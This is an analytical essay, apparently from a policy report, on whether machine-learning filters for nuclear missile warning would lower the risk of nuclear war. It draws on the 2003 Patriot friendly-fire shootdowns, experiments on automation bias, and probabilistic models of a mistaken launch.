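*Faking an attack* would be strange for a nuclear-armed state, which would risk retaliation. A third party might try it, or a state that wanted to see how the other side's forces react. The infrared experiments are little help here because they mostly hide objects from detection. It would be easier to put false data into the computers behind the sensors, as happened by accident in November 1979.

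*A hidden attack* is closer to what the infrared researchers have tested, but it may not require fooling a classifier. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a 2018 War on the Rocks article by a naval officer and a manager of research on detecting nuclear explosions, describes a scenario in which an enemy persuades officers that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite. Officers who think a surprise attack is unlikely already tend to look for harmless explanations. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, radar operators reported the approaching Japanese aircraft, and headquarters told them these were friendly bombers.

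*Contrived false alarms* work slowly. War on the Rocks warns that operators who have been fooled by such alarms will be reluctant to declare an emergency. By Bayes' rule, even a perfectly rational officer would have reason to trust alarms less. In the earlier example, where the chance of attack during a crisis was 1 in 1,000 in any hour, an alarm was real about nine times in ten. If an enemy causes one false alarm every 100 hours, or about one every four days, the same alarm is real only one time in 11.

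A learned filter could make this worse. If contrived alarms entered the operational logs as false tracks, later versions of a filter like Northrop's would learn to reject similar tracks, and the enemy could make the real attack resemble them. If the filter instead abstained on unfamiliar tracks and left them to the operators, an enemy could fill the operators' screens with such tracks. Both weaknesses remain guesses, because there appears to be no public experiment on either.

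### How far the results carry over to missile warning

A pedestrian is a faint, slow target that covers many pixels, while a ballistic missile seen from a satellite is a very bright point. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* gives an ICBM plume an infrared intensity of 10 million watts per steradian (a unit of solid angle). An attacker would have to dim the plume 100,000-fold to match the airframe of an SR-71, which the satellite would still detect 99.9% of the time. A civilian jet is ten times fainter than that, and the satellite would almost never detect it. A pattern on the missile's skin would not help the attacker either, because the whole missile fits inside one pixel.

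A missile's flight is as hard to disguise as its brightness. A person wearing a cold patch can still walk anywhere, but a long-range missile must fly too fast to resemble a fire if it is to reach its target. An attacker can change the timing of the burns or the shape of the path, but only within limits set by the distance to the target.

A faked attack has to fool both satellites and radars. Each false missile would need a hot source that climbed at the right speed, followed by radar echoes in the right places at the right times. The simplest way to produce all of that is to launch a real rocket, and the radars would then show where it was going. Requiring satellites and radars to agree gives less protection against hidden attacks, because an enemy can hide an attack by defeating either sensor.

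Secrecy also helps the defender, because an attacker cannot send thousands of queries to a warning filter and see its answers. Attacks that carry over between public detectors may carry over less well to a program trained on secret logs. But a country planning an attack knows its own missiles better than anyone else does, and it decides which flights the other side can record. It could build a substitute classifier from its own tests, or hide one way of flying a missile until the war. Secrecy also stops outside researchers from finding the filter's flaws before an attacker does.

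Most of these arguments concern deception. They are strong for ballistic missiles but weaker for cruise missiles and bombers, which are fainter and less predictable. They also apply less to distribution shift, since a filter can still reject a new missile whose plume the satellite has easily detected. The percentages from vehicles and drones should not be applied to missiles, because a missile track is only a few dozen measurements and contains much less irrelevant background for a classifier to learn from. The tendency to assign a new object to a familiar class with too much confidence is more general and probably applies to missiles too.

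### Whether older software is harder to fool

Hand-written rules are not learned from training data, and *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls programs that use them "insensitive to distribution shifts". They still generally performed worse than neural networks on images from a collection the networks had not been trained on. Six older rule-based programs, tested on 1,000 infrared images containing small targets, found between 62% and 82% of the targets, with false alarms covering 54 to 625 pixels per million. Sixteen existing neural networks, all trained on other image collections, found 79% to 88%, with 74 to 163 false pixels per million. A new network designed to cope with unfamiliar images found 90%, with 42 false pixels per million.

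This comparison is somewhat unfair to the rules used in missile warning, because those rules use motion and the images were stills. Fu and colleagues also did not test deliberate deception. An enemy who learned a rule's exact limits could try to stay just inside them, as with any threshold.

Engineers can work out beforehand what a rule will reject, but nobody can do that for a large neural network. The 50 copies that Rainey and colleagues trained behaved very differently on the same unfamiliar images. Rules based on physics also have the advantage that an enemy can only get round them by giving up something the missile needs, such as speed.

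A learned filter could work together with a rule. The filter would sort the ordinary false tracks, and the rule would keep a track on the screen if it climbed and accelerated like a long-range missile, whatever score the filter gave it. This would guard against a new missile type and against an attempt to hide a known one. The filter would have to leave new tracks visible until their speed was clear. The rule would not help against contrived alarms, because real rockets launched by an enemy to wear the operators down would pass its test every time.

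## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and operators' trust in automated warnings

Officers have to decide how far to believe a filter or a fused score, however good it is. Outsiders cannot watch missile-warning crews do this, so the nearest wartime evidence comes from the Patriot, an American air-defence system whose computers classify whatever its radar tracks. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after the system reported enemy missiles, killing three airmen.

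### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In its semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in its automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot since the late 1970s, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles. Hawley thought this logic suited Safeguard, which would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and friendly aircraft fly.

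The Patriot batteries in Iraq were deployed to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. They had no general air-defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and descending towards its base in Kuwait. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the official inquiry, reports that a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The Tornado's descent matched the computer's stored criteria for such missiles, and the aircraft had not answered an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer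 automatically. Its IFF equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, and its crew did not know. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but nothing would fire until someone had checked the warning. According to Hawley, on 2 April the system reported a nonexistent ballistic missile, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

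US Central Command, which ran the war, published a different account, summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that account, a battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also mistook the aircraft for a missile and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. Each report made the operators more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

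Central Command did not explain how operators could mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile. Hawley's explanation is that the track never came from the aircraft. The two accounts may partly overlap if interference produced similar false tracks at both batteries. Either way, the agreement between the batteries was weak evidence of a real missile, because they used the same kind of radar and much the same software, and a single fault could have misled both.

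### What the inquiries blamed

The British board found no single cause for the loss of the Tornado. It listed eight contributory factors, including the IFF fault, the route the aircraft had to fly and misleading instructions to aircrew. Several of the others concern how the Patriot crew came to believe the computer:

- **Criteria.** Programmers had based the definition of an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide, so it was very broad. The board thought it should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.
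- **Training.** The Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It did not concentrate on recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.
- **Isolation.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

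Central Command put more weight on the Tornado's transponder, the device that answers IFF signals. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the Defense Science Board wrote that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly in the war, and that training exercises had already exposed the problem. If friendly aircraft often fail to answer, silence is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, so the crew's one check on the computer was much less useful than it appeared.

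The Defense Science Board also found that the Patriots' largely automatic procedure, which suited a heavy missile attack, did not fit the war. Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas the Patriots defended, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The Patriots mistakenly shot down only one aircraft per 20,500 sorties, but this still made up two of their 11 engagements, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. For only one engagement in 100 to hit a friendly aircraft, the error rate would have had to be about one in 450,000 sorties. The same base-rate problem makes most alarms false in nuclear warning.

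Automation bias only partly explains the shootdowns. The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no contrary evidence to ignore, and it followed its rules. The Army had taught crews to trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. Hawley adds that the Army reduced crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War, when its confidence in the automatic mode was high.

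### Experiments with wrong advice

Experiments can separate the effect of a machine's advice from the effects of orders and training. The largest in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most test rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI program or a human analyst, described in the instructions as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

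People changed their answers 23% of the time. With other factors held constant, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little. The evidence for excessive trust is weaker than the evidence for this rise and fall, because switching was sometimes right. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would give 2.5, so many had good reason to take advice.

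Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

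The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against the public's 52%. The researchers adjusted for this, but they could not show that military training caused the difference. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, while testing made little difference to the public. That is sensible, but it would also make operators less likely to doubt a thoroughly tested warning filter when it was wrong.

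Experts can be misled more badly than the cadets were. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
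|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Ten good suggestions were apparently enough to make even very experienced readers wrong more often than right when the advice was bad. Operators might trust a warning filter even more, because it could have given good results for years.

Other studies found smaller effects. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. By those figures, the AI would improve average accuracy if it was right more than about a quarter of the time. Average accuracy is a poor guide for nuclear warning, however, because one wrongly accepted attack report could outweigh any number of correctly dismissed fires.

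In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine of the reviewed studies found automation bias and four did not. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their own jobs. Many of the studies that found it used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. This is a good reason to discount the largest effects, though the mammography readers were experts doing a familiar task.

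Time pressure, which is severe in missile warning, does not have a consistent effect on how much people rely on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which they relied on it more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less.

### Alarms that people stop believing

Operators can also ignore a machine that is right. Researchers call this disuse, and false alarms often cause it, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). No public experiment appears to have put missile-warning operators through months of false alarms and then a real attack, so the evidence is indirect.

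Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust an AI system more after it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted anyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice. AI advice appeared in four of the nine versions of each round, so the public sample should have produced about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 easier rounds with advice. The analysis covers 1,592, close to that total, which suggests that it includes people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with them.

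In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the opposite error by accepting a wrong identification.

A whole organisation can also stop using a system. Hawley writes that after the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask. Two mistakes had therefore led to a restriction that largely disabled a defence that had probably stopped all nine missiles it engaged, although Iraq happened to fire no more after that.

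False alarms do not always make people complacent. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a review of the 1991 Gulf War, found at least 60 false reports of missile attacks in the area around Kuwait. It concluded that these may have made attacks seem more frequent than they were. Perhaps soldiers in the field often did not find out that an alarm was false, whereas operators in a warning centre usually do. NORAD's officers kept evaluating alerts in 1979 and early 1980, though nearly all of their frequent missile display conferences found no threat. A procedure that requires people to respond may protect against disuse, but they may still take later alarms less seriously.

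A good filter should reduce disuse by removing many of the false tracks that lead operators to expect no real threat. But this also gives operators more reason to trust the filter, which raises the risk of automation bias.

### Six satellite operators and a classifier

One published experiment does involve missile-warning work. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes a dashboard for infrared satellite data that combines a classifier, a false-data filter, a tool that compares new tracks with past ones, and a tool that recommends which data to collect next. Six US Space Force satellite operators used it in a live exercise with simulated data. They found it more usable than their current systems, and together with the software they characterised the data more accurately than the software did alone.

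A trial with six people can show that a design works at all, expose a confusing display, and reveal a large, consistent benefit. If the dashboard made no difference and each operator had an even chance of beating the software, all six would beat it with probability (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. At least five of the six would beat it about 11% of the time.

An exercise with six people is too small to show that operators rarely accept a dangerous error. Even if each of them had faced one wrong and important verdict and all six had rejected it, the share of operators who would accept such a verdict could still be as high as 39%, by the method used earlier for the Northrop filter. The operators also knew that researchers were watching, and the exercise was short, while complacency would probably take months of uneventful shifts to develop.

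Comparing operators who use the classifier with the software alone does not show whether the classifier improves human judgement. They may outperform the software because they are skilled, even if some of its advice makes their judgement worse. Measuring the classifier's effect also requires testing the operators without it.

### Little practice at doubting

A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation bias errors with a program that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A warning filter that is almost always right would be the first kind of program.

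If a filter made one dangerous mistake a year and five crews shared the watch, each crew would face such a mistake about once every five years. Many military postings are shorter than that, and most operators would leave without ever having needed to overrule the filter. Hawley similarly complains that Patriot operators do not stay in the job long enough to become truly proficient.

Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, apply this to nuclear warning. Attacks are so rare that a program which reports "no attack" will be right almost every time, so its users may overestimate its accuracy. They also imagine a sergeant in 2028 who used to check each warning against the sensor's settings and raw output. New machine-learning tools have made those data inaccessible, and the sergeant has less than two minutes to evaluate an alert. This loss of access is plausible,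 since filters save time partly by hiding detail.

Petrov had reason to distrust his warning system because it was new and rushed. An officer using a mature filter would not have that reason for doubt either, and few operators of a trained classifier will know how it classifies a signal.

The comparison with the Patriot is limited because a battery crew could fire on its own authority, while a missile-warning operator passes a report to other people, who can check other sensors. But those people may trust the report more because a trained operator has approved it, just as Patriot crews became more confident when other batteries appeared to agree.

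### Remedies and the evidence for them

Warning systems should show operators the data behind their verdicts. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile. If the display had also shown the object's speed and height, they would have had something to check, though perhaps not enough to change their minds within a minute. The experimental evidence is indirect but supports this recommendation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to a program more when its output is harder to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

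The program's own explanations are less promising. According to the same medical review, they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Raw data are better because they do not depend on the classifier's reasoning, although the operator needs the skill to read them. Operators on a busy shift could not check the raw data for every track, so the display should show them automatically for any track that might trigger a nuclear alert.

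Supervisors could train operators by planting errors in the filter's output. The finding about varying accuracy suggests that people check a program more when it sometimes fails. If supervisors added 52 recordings of real launches, mislabelled as false, to the roughly 5,200 tracks that the Northrop filter would mark as false each month, an operator would find a mistake in about one marked track in 100, instead of perhaps one in 27,000, and checking would be worth the effort. Supervisors could also plant fires or glints that are rated as missiles, so that operators practise resisting false alarms.

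The Patriot's record shows how hard it is to train crews to question automated warnings. The Army's own inquiry criticised Patriot training for "rote drills" that did little for critical thinking. After 2003 the Army added cases like the two shootdowns and taught crews to question the computer's classification. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. Crews seem to have learned the specific examples better than the general habit of questioning the computer, so trainers would need to keep inventing new errors.

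Planting errors in the live warning system would be dangerous, since test data on live displays caused the alarm of November 1979. Supervisors could run the exercises on a separate simulator, but operators would know to expect errors. One compromise is to plant errors only in tracks that the filter has already dismissed, on a screen not connected to the reporting system.

One option is to have somebody judge without seeing the system's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes earlier research as finding that people rely less on an AI when they have to decide before seeing its advice. The radiography experiment fits this, since its participants gave a diagnosis before receiving any AI feedback, and wrong feedback reduced their accuracy far less than it reduced the mammography readers'. But the radiography and mammography studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

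In a warning centre, one operator could work with the filter while a colleague examined the same track without seeing its rating. Suppose that when the filter is wrong, the first operator accepts its verdict half the time and the colleague independently makes the same mistake one time in five. Both would then be wrong in one such case in ten. They could work at the same time, so the check need not use up any of the warning time. The benefit shrinks if the data would mislead any operator, and it disappears if the colleague overhears the verdict. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, reports from several posts reinforced one error.

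The centre would need a rule for disagreements. Letting either person cancel an alarm would increase the risk of a missed attack. It would be safer to keep the track on display and send both judgements to the next level of command, where officers could consult another type of sensor.

Warning operators that the system is fallible is easy but probably has little effect. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians who read chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. The cadets did respond to information about testing, so an accurate record of the filter's past errors may work better than a general warning.

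Falcone and colleagues want to allow more time by letting the president order a delayed retaliation and cancel it if the warning proves false. Operators could then keep checking a warning after reporting it. This is a policy argument, and nobody has tested how the change would affect operators. The British finding that the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited shows that a little more time can help a classifier, as well as a person, correct a mistake.

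The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control. Hawley doubts that oversight alone is enough, because people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then taking over within seconds. They do better when they regularly have to make judgments. This is a reason to plant errors for operators to catch and to have them make their own assessments, rather than only having a person approve the output.

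### What pledges of human control cover

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi pledged that no machine would order a nuclear strike by itself. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* proposes extending the pledge to conventional attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons, which could also start a nuclear war.

The pledge does not restrict AI in early warning, so a government could fully comply while using a classifier to select which tracks an operator sees. It also sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require the person deciding to have any information that the software has not processed.

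Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. The declaration urges states to train personnel to understand what their systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce automation bias. A provisional text from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 called for measures to detect and correct the bias. Neither document specifies how much training is enough or how a state would show that the training had worked.

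American air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined the term, and that developers claimed to meet it when there was little more than "a warm body" at the controls. People decided to fire on the Tornado, so a pledge to keep humans in control of firing decisions, like the Biden–Xi one on nuclear weapons, would have permitted that shootdown. To cover warnings as well, governments would have to promise that whoever judges an alarm can see each sensor's data separately and has the authority to doubt the machine. Other countries could not easily verify either promise.

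## Whether fewer false alarms would lower the risk of nuclear war

Even if a filter works as designed and operators stay alert, it might do little to prevent a nuclear war. Its effect depends on which false alarms it removes and how leaders behave once they have a more reliable warning system.

### Which alarms a filter would remove

From January 1979 to June 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences, according to Hart and Goldwater. Each followed a detection or a change in the sensors' set-up. Another 147 conferences dealt with possible threats to North America. Four alerts went up to a threat assessment conference, and none to a missile attack conference. A filter for satellite tracks would work mostly on the routine detections, where an error wastes time and attention, but a war could start by mistake only at the top level, the missile attack conference, which the president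 joins.

Low-level and serious alerts do not necessarily rise and fall together. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives NORAD's figures for seven years:

| Year | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
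| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |

Conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold, while threat assessment conferences stopped after 1980. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. NORAD had also changed its procedure so that if a sensor site could not confirm a launch, the commander would probably look for a fault instead of calling in more senior people. Serious alerts can therefore disappear while minor ones multiply, although three years without a serious alert could be luck.

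*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives the often-quoted figure of 1,152 "moderately serious false alarms" from warning systems, nearly three a week. This figure probably combines the 999 conferences in Marsh's middle column with those from another year. Many of those conferences evaluated real Soviet test launches, so calling them all false alarms is misleading.

### A break-even calculation

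GAO lists five serious alerts for the same eighteen months, one more than the senators did. The additional one is the second alarm of June 1980, for which officers did not call a threat assessment conference. Three of the five alerts came from false data, one from a misread rocket body and one from a real Soviet launch.

If a filter removed 80% of misread objects, the cut reported for Northrop's filter, it would eliminate the equivalent of 0.8 of an alert out of the five, or 16%. If it also removed 80% of harmless launches, the total would be 32%. Both figures overstate the likely benefit of Northrop's filter, which does not handle radar data and is meant to keep every real missile, harmless or not.

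The risk of war from these alerts is roughly

risk = number of serious false alerts × chance that leaders act on one

A filter that cuts alerts by 16% no longer lowers the risk if people become about 1.2 times (1 ÷ 0.84) as likely to believe the alerts that remain. For a 32% cut, the break-even figure is about 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.68). Including the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995 raises the cuts to 23% and 46%, and the break-even figures to about 1.3 and 1.8. But these are the famous cases, and nobody outside the Soviet and Russian forces knows how many of their alarms came from false data.

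An increase of 1.2 to 1.5 times seems plausible, because extensive testing of the adviser had a larger effect on the West Point cadets. Even a perfectly rational officer should trust a more reliable system more. When nearly all alarms are false, removing 16% of them raises the odds that a given alarm is real by the same factor of about 1.2. On an ordinary day this would not matter, because raising the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1.2 in 1,000 would not persuade anyone to launch.

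Trust in the filter can also help. In the three cases of false data, the satellites had detected nothing, and officers used that to reject the alarms. If they had trusted the satellite feed more, they would have rejected the alarms with more confidence. But officers might extend that trust to the whole warning system, including displays the filter has never checked.

### Models of a mistaken launch

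Several researchers have tried to calculate the risk directly. Marsh's thesis compares two versions of launch on warning. The stricter version keeps the two-sensor rule, while the looser one lets the president launch after only one kind of sensor has detected an attack.

There were six threat assessment conferences in the six years from 1978 to 1983, or one a year. Under the one-sensor version, Marsh concluded, a president who acted on such an alert could start an accidental war after an average of only a year. Under the two-sensor version, a second false alarm has to occur while the first is still unresolved. Marsh allowed 27 minutes for this, which is the 30-minute flight of an ICBM less three minutes to carry out a launch order:

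P(second false alarm within 27 minutes) ≈ 27 ÷ (365 × 24 × 60) ≈ 0.00005

That gives an average wait of more than 19,000 years for a double false alarm, assuming the two false alarms are independent. If one in 100 false alarms had a cause that affected both kinds of sensor, a double false alarm would occur about once a century.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a more detailed model of mistaken launches by the United States or Russia. It is a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a failure. For each kind of false alarm,

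yearly rate of mistaken launches = yearly rate of alarms × chance that an alarm reaches the leaders × chance that they launch

The model adds up these rates for calm periods and crises. Because the inputs are very uncertain, the researchers drew them at random from plausible ranges 10,000 times. The median result was a 0.9% chance of a mistaken launch each year, and nine out of ten results fell between 0.02% and 7%. When the researchers assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm periods, the median fell to 0.3%.

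About half of the average risk came from crises, although the model assumes they are rare. Its most likely rate is one crisis every 50 years, and each lasts 13 to 30 days. Under the model's full ranges, the two countries would be in crisis about 0.16% of the time, or 14 hours in an average year. An hour of crisis is therefore roughly 600 times as dangerous as an hour of calm in the model.

The model's estimated risk is so high in crises partly because it relaxes the two-sensor rule. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, any two of which were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so a false alarm from one kind of sensor could be enough for high confidence. NORAD was also prepared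 to treat an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as evidence of attack.

This is the best argument in the models for a filter. If a single sensor can be enough, minor false alarms matter, and the filter works on exactly those. In the model, a minor alarm becomes dangerous in a crisis if nobody has resolved it by the time leaders must decide. If w is the time available and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm,

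chance that the alarm is still unresolved = e^(−w ÷ y)

In the model, the most likely value of y, the average time needed to resolve an alarm, is 3.5 minutes. American leaders facing a submarine attack might have about 3.25 minutes, which would leave 40% of alarms unresolved. Russian leaders facing an ICBM attack might have 16 minutes, which would leave only 1% unresolved. If a better classifier halved the time needed, these figures would fall to 16% and about 0.01%. Resolving alarms faster could therefore lower the risk as much as having fewer of them, provided the classifier still worked in a crisis. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, a Chatham House article, Messmer (2025) doubts that it would, because there is so little data from nuclear crises to train on.

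### What the models cannot settle

Barrett and colleagues also tested what would happen with fewer false alarms, and the risk fell by less than the number of alarms did. But this result comes mainly from a statistical assumption. No American alert has ever reached the missile attack conference. The model therefore estimates the chance of that from the number of serious alerts, n, that stopped short of it:

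average chance of reaching the leaders = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

At the model's average of 0.86 serious alerts a year for 37 years, n is about 32, the chance that an alert reaches the leaders is 1 in 34, and about 0.025 alerts a year reach them. If alerts had been half as frequent throughout, n would be about 16, the chance 1 in 18, and the yearly figure 0.024. The estimated risk falls by only 6% because a record with fewer harmless alerts gives less reason for confidence. A filter installed now would not change the past record, so if the chance stayed at 1 in 34, halving future alerts would halve the risk. The break-even calculation raises the question of whether the chance would stay the same, and the model contains no evidence on it.

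The chance that leaders would launch is also mostly a guess. For calm periods, the model's average estimate is one in three, based on a single case, the 1995 Norwegian rocket alarm. For crises, it uses a range from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. If Podvig is right to doubt that the 1995 alarm reached Yeltsin, the estimate for calm periods would rise, because the model would have no case of a leader deciding not to launch.

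Other estimates are lower. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 forecasters with strong records. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, from any cause, and the median forecaster gave 1%. A 0.9% yearly risk of a mistaken launch by just two countries would add up to 17% over the same 21 years. Some of those launches might kill fewer than 10 million people, but such cases are probably too few to explain the difference.

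The historical record is not much help in choosing between these figures. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a mistaken launch rule out only a yearly risk above 8%, with 95% confidence. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 14 routes to nuclear war and 60 historical incidents, but gives no probabilities because historians disagree about how close the incidents came to war. False alarms start only some of the 14 routes. Even a perfect filter would not lower the risk of a deliberate first strike, or of leaders deliberately escalating a conventional war to a nuclear one.

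### More time to decide, or more reason to launch

Writers who favour AI in early warning mostly argue that it would give leaders more time and better information. Messmer thinks it could let them decide more slowly and calm a crisis. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), which cites several other researchers, AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* lists better warning among the benefits that could partly offset the dangers of AI, such as disinformation during a crisis.

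The time to be gained varies with the weapon. In Marsh's timelines, a president has 13 to 20 minutes to decide how to respond to an ICBM attack, but at most two and a half if a submarine fires from close to the coast. Saving a minute would add 40% to two and a half minutes but only 5 to 8% to the time available in an ICBM attack. A classifier cannot shorten the wait for a missile to rise above the radar's horizon.

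A state could also use better warning to launch faster or with less hesitation. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted launch on warning once their sensors allowed it, and China seems to be moving the same way as its sensors improve. The incentive is easy to show with the earlier invented figures for a crisis, in which an alarm was real 91% of the time. If a filter removed 80% of the false alarms and no real ones, an alarm would be real 98% of the time. A leader who weighed the two possible mistakes would launch only if

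chance that the attack is real > F ÷ (F + M)

F is the harm of launching on a false alarm, and M is the harm of failing to launch during a real attack.

| F compared with M | Certainty needed | Without the filter (91%) | With the filter (98%) | Effect on mistaken launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as bad | 83% | Launches | Launches | 80% fewer |
| 20 times as bad | 95% | Waits | Launches | Rise from none to some |
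| 100 times as bad | 99% | Waits | Waits | None |

The same filter can prevent mistaken launches, cause them or make no difference, depending on how cautious the leader already was. No real leader does this calculation, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who wants to be nearly certain before launching.

Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argued that the American system probably gives fewer serious false alarms than the Russian one but could carry a higher risk of a mistaken launch, because officers who regard it as reliable may not question a false warning that looks credible. He thought the decline of Russia's system in the 1990s had probably made the country safer, since operators had learned not to rely on it. A sudden upgrade would be especially dangerous because confidence would rise before anyone had experience of the new system's errors. By the same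 argument, a machine-learning filter is safer if it first runs for some years alongside the old software and officers receive a record of its mistakes.

Podvig's claim that a worse system can be safer holds only if operators know the system is bad and their leaders can wait. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* describes a fictional case in which a Russian satellite reports flares near American missile fields and space debris then destroys it. With few other working sensors, officers cannot tell whether the loss was an accident or the start of an attack. During a crisis, this uncertainty could frighten them more than reliable information would.

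### The cost of missing an attack

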